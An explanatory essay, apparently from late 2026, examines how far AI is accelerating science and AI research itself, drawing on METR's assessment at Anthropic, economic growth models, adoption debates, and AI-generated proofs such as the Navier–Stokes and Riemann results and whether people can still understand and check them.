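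That works less well when discoveries build on one another. A century has room for ten successive ten-year developments, but if each takes 6.04 years, a decade has room for only one and part of the next. A compressed century of this kind could contain as many discoveries as a real one, but few could build on the others. Amodei believes that many of the big discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent, and his estimate depends on this.

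### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar figure for science and technology as a whole. They start from the supply of research labour. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the AI workforce grows about 25-fold a year, because the supply of chips for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and more efficient models let the same chips do about ten times as much work.

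MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems will likely contribute as much to research as all human researchers together within two decades. After that, growth in the AI workforce would account for most of the growth in total research effort. They expect that effort to grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, even if training runs stopped getting bigger and AI research didn't set off a runaway feedback loop.

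They then work out how much would be enough, using the research equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values for the whole economy. Raising the pace of progress tenfold takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times as much research effort. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year to hold that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The two together come to a factor of roughly 620. (These values put r at about 0.3, far too low for technology in general to run away by itself. The push comes from outside, from the growing supply of AI labour.)

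The calculation so far treats research as pure thought. To correct for that, MacAskill and Moorhouse write research effort as C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. The 0.7 is based on the share of research spending that goes on labour. If P never grew, thinking would have to increase about 9,800-fold instead of 620-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is a thousandth of the increase they expect.

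But the formula they chose makes physical limits look mild, because it lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of laboratories. With P fixed, ten million times as much thinking still raises research effort about 80,000-fold. Amdahl's law, with the same 70% share for thinking, allows at most a 3.3-fold gain (1/0.3). The estimate therefore depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which varies between fields and which nobody has measured for AI researchers on this scale.

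MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this in a footnote. They try a more pessimistic model, which they credit to Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. On this model, they write, the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

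Critics also object that the comparison of 25-fold growth with 4% counts better chips and software for AI researchers but ignores the better tools that human researchers get every year. This is fair, but the gap is so wide that it changes little. A more serious objection is that the trends depend on one another, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if the algorithms stopped improving. Still, growth of 2.5-fold a year, half the rate in the cautious scenario, would give almost the required 10,000-fold increase in a decade.

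The critics' other complaint was that high scores on science questions and coding tests are weak evidence that a system can do research. Scores have risen a lot since the critics wrote in 2025, but doing well on a test is still different from doing the job. One of the two authors replied that he thought tenfold progress in all areas was unlikely by 2030. He also accepted the point about slow steps, noting that if some tasks take up 20% of a researcher's time, speeding them up a thousandfold makes the researcher at most 25% faster.

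### Can the slow steps shrink?

MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies to the problem of slow experiments. They first argue that the average pace across fields matters, not the pace of the slowest field. Medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly. They are right about total progress, but most people hoping for a century of progress would be disappointed if it left out medicine.

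Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But a protein's structure is only one of the things a drug designer needs to know, and AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories. Simulating a whole patient would require kinds of data that don't exist yet, and collecting them would take many slow experiments.

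Running experiments in parallel helps when researchers already know which options they want to test. If they have six candidate materials and each test takes a year, testing all six at once saves five years. But if each result determines what to try next, the tests have to run one after another. AI could reduce the number of rounds needed by choosing better experiments and learning more from each. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that with so much AI thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning the experiments. The length of each round would still depend on processes such as how quickly cells grow or patients respond to treatment.

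Robot laboratories would remove the delays caused by people needing sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot can work about five times as many hours as a full-time employee. That speeds up jobs such as preparing samples, but it doesn't shorten the two weeks a culture might need to grow, because the culture already grows overnight.

Automated factories could do more, because they could make the equipment for further factories. A power plant or high-tech factory now takes one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an illustration in which a set of automated factories can build an equal set in two years, and three quarters of the factories are used for this. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. That growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it amounts to only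 a 16-fold increase in a decade, and it can't begin until people have built the first capable robots.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think later doublings could take months or even less. They mention that fruit flies, which are complicated self-copying machines, can double their total mass in under a week. The comparison shows that physics allows fast replication, but it is weak evidence about factories, which need inputs that flies don't, such as steel, chips and electricity.

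Approval differs from the other slow steps because people could shorten it just by deciding to. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires them to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Holding it sooner required no advance in biology. But the notice exists so that people can read the evidence and object, which means that some of the time in the slow steps lets people influence what happens. Cutting the six years to 50 weeks would leave them less influence, unless they could also review evidence faster.

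### From invention to everyday use

An invention changes little until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from this that AI's effects will arrive gradually, even if its abilities keep advancing quickly. They restate the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and still expect the effects to be profound, comparable to those of electricity.

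They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters start making simple apps with it, and finally society adapts, perhaps by giving everyone software tailored to them. The last stage can require new laws or reorganised institutions, which are hard to hurry. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

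Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that recursive self-improvement would not remove these delays, because their causes, such as a hospital's purchasing rules, lie outside the AI system. They add that many of the limits should stay, so their argument is partly a recommendation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within about ten years, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* focuses on the evidence in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, for detecting sepsis in hospitals, missed two thirds of cases.

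AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from unusually cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users set the pace of adoption. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, doctors began asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for permission; in one survey, 76% had used it for clinical decisions. People can adopt a general AI system quickly because they can consult it much as they would a colleague. The group expects none of the users who matter most in its forecast (AI companies, governments and armed forces) to wait decades.

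Both sides could be right about different steps. A doctor can start checking treatment plans with a chatbot in an afternoon, but a new drug reaches her patients only after trials and approval. Researchers who adopt AI quickly speed up the thinking, but slow adoption elsewhere delays the benefits. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has higher barriers to adoption, especially where companies need to build robots and refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome those barriers.

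The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from AI systems learning inefficiently, and better systems could learn from much less data. This is a good reply about driving, but it doesn't apply to a drug whose side effects appear after five years, because those years have to pass before there is anything to learn from.

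### Has AI shortened the path so far?

Adoption figures can't settle this question, because they measure use rather than results. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A large Danish survey of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI found effects of less than 1% on their pay and hours. Both results predate the much more capable systems of 2026, so they show how slowly effects followed the first chatbots, but little about what today's systems can do.

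The evidence from medicine is also inconclusive so far. If trials and approval take six years, a treatment that AI helped to conceive in 2025 won't reach patients until 2031.

Software gives faster feedback, but the amount of code written doesn't measure how many programs get finished. AI Futures Project cites Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as saying in 2025 that AI already wrote 30% of the company's code. That figure doesn't show whether Microsoft finished any product sooner.

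Amdahl's law shows how far apart the two counts could be. Suppose that coding makes up 40% of the work on a new program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fixing it and getting colleagues to agree. If AI made coding three times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a company could release only about 36% more programs a year. Software ought to be one of the easiest fields to speed up, because it requires no cell cultures and little construction.

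More releases would not necessarily mean more use, either. The additional programs might not be very good, or people might already have most of the software they want and no more time to try new programs.

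## How much has AI sped up AI research, and what do people still decide?

An AI company can use far more software than most firms can, because its programs mainly help build and test its next model and don't need customers. If AI speeds up any field of research early, it should be AI research.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic trying to determine how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic improvements, counts of code, figures for spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

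Most of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR is less sure about messier work.

Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal, and adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development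 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

METR had no obvious motive to exaggerate. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected to find much acceleration. This makes its account somewhat credible, but outsiders can examine only one large piece of the evidence, a graph of test scores.

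### A line that gets steeper

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale so that early chatbots and current models can be compared. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, the later rate is about 29 points a year, which means the earlier rate was about 15.

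The graph includes three models that Anthropic had not released, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. These models make it hard to attribute the result to a single jump alone. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump with Claude Mythos, a larger model from early 2026, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

Even so, a one-off jump could explain part of the rise. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, Ord gets a line only about 1.4 times as steep as before. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the scores well. On Ord's figure, Anthropic would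 now make a year's worth of progress at its old pace in about eight and a half months, compared with a little over six on METR's.

METR tried other statistical methods, sets of tests and selections of models, and nearly every version gave an estimate near two, though Ord's 1.4 is within METR's range. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. He may well be right, but his reply can't persuade anyone who hasn't seen the redacted evidence. For now it seems reasonable to be confident that progress has accelerated, but much less confident that its pace has doubled.

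Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when one compares its models with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. If it was catching up, some of the extra speed may have come from using what others had already worked out. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

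The scores could also understate AI's progress. Rodriguez notes that results on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even as AI systems have begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic does use more computing power every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, and steady growth can't by itself make a line steeper. (Ord's objection survives this, because a company whose total grows steadily can still put an unusually large part of it into one model.)

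METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that such causes explain why the faster pace has lasted. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, for example, it would be only about 1.2 times the original pace without AI.

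Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The public part is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, and that researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a great deal. One said that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed at Anthropic in the same months. The 80% claim therefore has the least public support, even though it is the claim that distinguishes a self-improving loop from an unusually productive year at one company.

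### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already set a threshold for worrying acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

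In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL reports that METR, in a separate review, concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

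In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. In the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's later assessment included newer models, so it partly supersedes Anthropic's finding, but the two may disagree less than they seem to. If AI raised the pace of progress from 1.2 to 2 times its earlier rate, progress doubled overall, but AI contributed a factor of only about 1.7.

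Anthropic has since changed its account. In its IPO filing in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report on the question within weeks. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Rodriguez adds that the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

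The threshold is purely about speed and its cause, so crossing it doesn't show who makes the decisions.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with the model Claude Mythos 5, they had reported being about six times as productive.

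According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's staff surveys gave little evidence because of who answered them, how the questions were worded and how poorly people can judge such things.

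But even if the 12 were accurate, progress might only double. Cotra explains why in three steps.

1. AI capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Suppose they used to supply 60% of progress. To double the total, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a formula like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse used for thinking and equipment. The pace then rises only with the square root of the labour, so a factor of 2.7 requires researchers to work about seven times as fast.
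3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers then need ever more help from AI just to hold the new pace.

The table applies the first two steps, with the same 60%, to several speeds of research work.

| Researchers work faster by | Algorithms improve faster by | Overall progress is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.6× |
| 7× | 2.7× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.5× |

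A twelvefold gain would therefore raise the overall pace about 2.5-fold at first, and the third step would then lower that figure. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of faster progress, Anthropic would need about a tenfold gain to keep going at double speed. She means that each researcher would do everything ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because some of their work would overlap.

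Her figure of ten is close to the staff's 12, but this doesn't confirm either number. The weight on labour is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the sevenfold requirement in the table falls to about fourfold, and with 0.35 it rises to about 17-fold. The calculation does show that the staff's reports and METR's estimate don't contradict each other.

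The amount of code gives a lower estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. If coding was half of a researcher's job and nothing else became faster, the same kind of formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8, which is the first row of the table. Even that assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code. It may be less useful, because people who can have a program written in a minute tend to ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves.

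### Work that AI leads

These figures measure how much faster people work, not how much of AI R&D is automated. Anthropic estimated the extent of automation in its own research in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. By its estimate, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means carrying a task from beginning to end while people supervise. That is a very large rise for six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well they judged what counts as leading.

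OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), an article by Help Net Security, reports that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

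In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues, who are independent researchers, tested AI agents on whole projects by giving them the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't show how often this happens, and both companies have since built stronger models. The case studies do suggest that an AI system can finish every technical step of a project and still not produce research that an expert would accept.

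In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam raises a broader objection by comparing forecasts based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. In real work, which is messier than a benchmark, the tasks that AI can complete are far shorter. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released anything as detailed.

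His evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a benchmark curve to tasks lasting months or years. It is weaker against METR's finding, which concerns the pace at one company, mostly with AI as an assistant. An assistant that can be trusted with an hour's work at a time might speed up a researcher a great deal, because she can give it another task as soon as it finishes. But Naam and METR both suspect that AI does better on tests with clear answers than on the rest of the job, and the 1.9 figure comes entirely from such tests.

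### Who decides what

People at these companies still choose the goals. OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic told METR that research goes faster mainly because AI assists people, and less because of AI's fully autonomous contributions. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

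People also judge the results. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review the code that Claude writes, and in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, it took human experts to see that the finished work was not good enough. The companies' staff decide which models to train and when to release them. Anthropic, for example, used its newest models for its own research while the public was still using older ones.

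AI systems now do most of the work between setting a research goal and judging the results. They write much of the code, run experiments and test many ideas. In about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, they also make the many small choices that lead from a question to an answer. Those choices can affect the larger ones that people make. A researcher who gives Claude ten ideas and pursues the two that "stick" chooses the direction herself, but she relies on Claude's results and may never learn that a third idea failed because of a careless test. The volume of work makes such errors harder to catch. If reviewing a colleague's code took an hour a day in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with equal care would take eight hours a day.

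Still, AI has probably made AI research at one leading company substantially faster, and people there can still redirect or stop the work. That counts against the idea that any AI-driven acceleration takes decisions away from people. The evidence is modest, though, because two years of progress in one year is much less than a decade of progress in one year, and people might keep their influence at double speed but lose it at ten times the speed.

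The evidence will also go out of date quickly. It describes October 2026, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR also looked for a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months, including the shortage of computing power for experiments that had worried Ho and Whitfill. It found none, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in the result. It can't rule out that progress will become much faster within six months. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in the previous six months, so even without extrapolating to 2027, a claim that people direct the research needs new evidence every few months.

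Some of that evidence may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and much the same access to its systems as its own risk staff have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, and the company can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

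## Can people still understand what AI systems discover?

Access to a laboratory's research helps only people who can make sense of what they find there. Keeping track of research can mean four different things:

- knowing that a result exists
- knowing that it is correct
- knowing why it holds
- knowing what it changes, for example which theories or plans it overturns

People can know that something works and what it makes possible without knowing why it works. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives the example of general anaesthesia, which doctors used in surgery for more than a century without fully understanding its mechanism.

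Since no single scientist understands a whole modern field, much of this knowledge has to be shared. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence yourself, as long as someone trustworthy has that evidence. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. But each part of an important result should have somebody who understands it and can answer questions about it.

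Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on an AI system differs from trusting a human expert, because the expert understands the result and others can question the expert and hold them to account. In their view, if no person understands an AI system's result, the community doesn't understand it either, however reliable the system is. They don't object to people learning with AI's help, since a mathematician who questions a chatbot about a proof until she can explain it herself has understood it.

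### A proof in 88 hours

The four kinds of knowledge are unusually easy to tell apart in mathematics, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems began to produce new mathematics faster than people could read it. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations that describe moving fluids. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time. (This is a finite-time singularity, like those in the growth equations.) OpenAI's proof constructs a vortex, driven by a smooth outside force, that shrinks, stretches and spins faster and faster until the equations break down.

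Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked together on the successful attempt and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting it into a form a computer could check took another 17 hours.

People have needed much longer. The paper is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians believed the result but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument at the end of October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

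These complaints are mostly about the writing. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help advance the field after "some serious re-writing", so he presumably believed that people could understand its ideas.

### What a computer check guarantees

Mathematicians accepted a proof they hadn't understood because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel rejects a proof unless every step follows from basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Even if an AI system tried thousands of faulty arguments first, the kernel only accepts one that works.

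People still have two things to check for themselves. One is whether the statement that the code proves is really the problem they care about. The other is whether the written proof makes the same argument as the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily the two can differ. They start with a simple claim: if x is at least −1, then

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

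The claim is true, but Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof of it, which factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the written argument.

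They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function, while the Lean code needs five. In another, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different method. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

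So people can be confident that the theorem is true, but no machine has checked the argument they are trying to learn from. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation in every case. Mathematicians can still compare a particular passage with its code, but this takes time from the few people who could be working out what the proof means.

### Seven hundred at once

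On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It later corrected others whose mistakes had invalidated their conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects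 most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better explanations in future releases. Their quality varied a lot. One mathematician told reporters he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another found that the ones he looked at cited earlier work better than OpenAI's previous efforts had.

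With this many results, it is hard even to know what exists. Sutherland wants OpenAI to list the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, because otherwise outsiders can't tell which problems are hard for the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that OpenAI did not release the individual prompts or computing times, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended releasing them. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, makes mathematical sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so at that point outsiders knew only that OpenAI claimed to have a result.

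Some mathematicians have coped by treating AI proofs as rough drafts. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, describes how Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found in September. OpenAI's October release turned out to contain a proof of the same conjecture, and Kogler posted their paper four hours later. He says their paper is much better than OpenAI's.

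If each of the 372 groups of results also took two specialists ten days, understanding them all would take one person about 30 working years. That isn't an impossible amount for the world's mathematicians, since 372 pairs could finish in ten days. But only a few people know enough about any one of these problems, and they would have to drop their own work. The next release might also arrive before they had finished. (Kogler's case is probably a favourable one, because he and his colleague did succeed in understanding the proof.)

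The releases may also weaken the mathematical community that has to explain them. Bañuelos quotes one mathematician who says that colleagues have become more reluctant to share unfinished work, in case somebody else solves the problem first. The mathematician Terence Tao compares a published AI solution to a film spoiler, saying that people can't explore a problem as richly once they know a solution exists.

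### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says in effect that the number of primes below any given value stays as close as possible to a well-known estimate. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after checking four things:

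1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It already belonged to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had run it.
3. The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

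This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't explain why. Alpöge chose the approach, but he could not fully explain the proof because Claude had supplied key steps that he had not yet mastered. He warned in a footnote that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports. Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought releasing a proof in this state was outrageous. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but agreed that proving something and understanding it "are now clearly two quite different things".

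Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so they mainly wanted to know why it was true. They hoped a proof would contain new ideas they could use elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such ideas.

People knew much of what the proof would change before they knew why it worked. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof establishes all of them at once. Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London, had already had a similar experience in number theory on a smaller scale. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his work but didn't make clear why its result was true. Weeks later, he still doubted that anyone understood it.

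Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI claimed to have found the fastest possible method for multiplying large grids of numbers, an operation that AI training uses constantly. Doubling the size of a grid would multiply the work by about 4.8 with this method, compared with 8 for the method that students learn. OpenAI checked the main claim in Lean, but the method's practical effect depends on how well people can make it run on real chips.

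Computers had helped prove famous theorems before. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni note that mathematicians came to accept this proof partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program. The Riemann proof is a mixed case because Alpöge chose the general strategy but Claude worked out much of the rest.

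Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a draft explanation of the proof's methods within days, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

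By the end of November 2026, the main results stood as follows.

| Result | Can outsiders read it? | Do they know that it is correct? | Can anyone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (September) | Yes | Generally accepted because of the Lean code, which differs from the paper | Mathematicians were still working through it in late October |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October) | Yes, apart from three that it withdrew | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | Some of them; specialists gave up on others |
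| OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof (October) | Not at its announcement | No | Unknown |
| Alpöge's Riemann proof (November) | Yes | Yes, by several independent checkers | Only in part |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster (November) | Yes, but one numerical part is missing | Nobody outside the team has reported checking it | The authors have written a 79-page paper |
| Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation (November) | Yes | Three independent checkers accept it | No full review by mathematicians yet |

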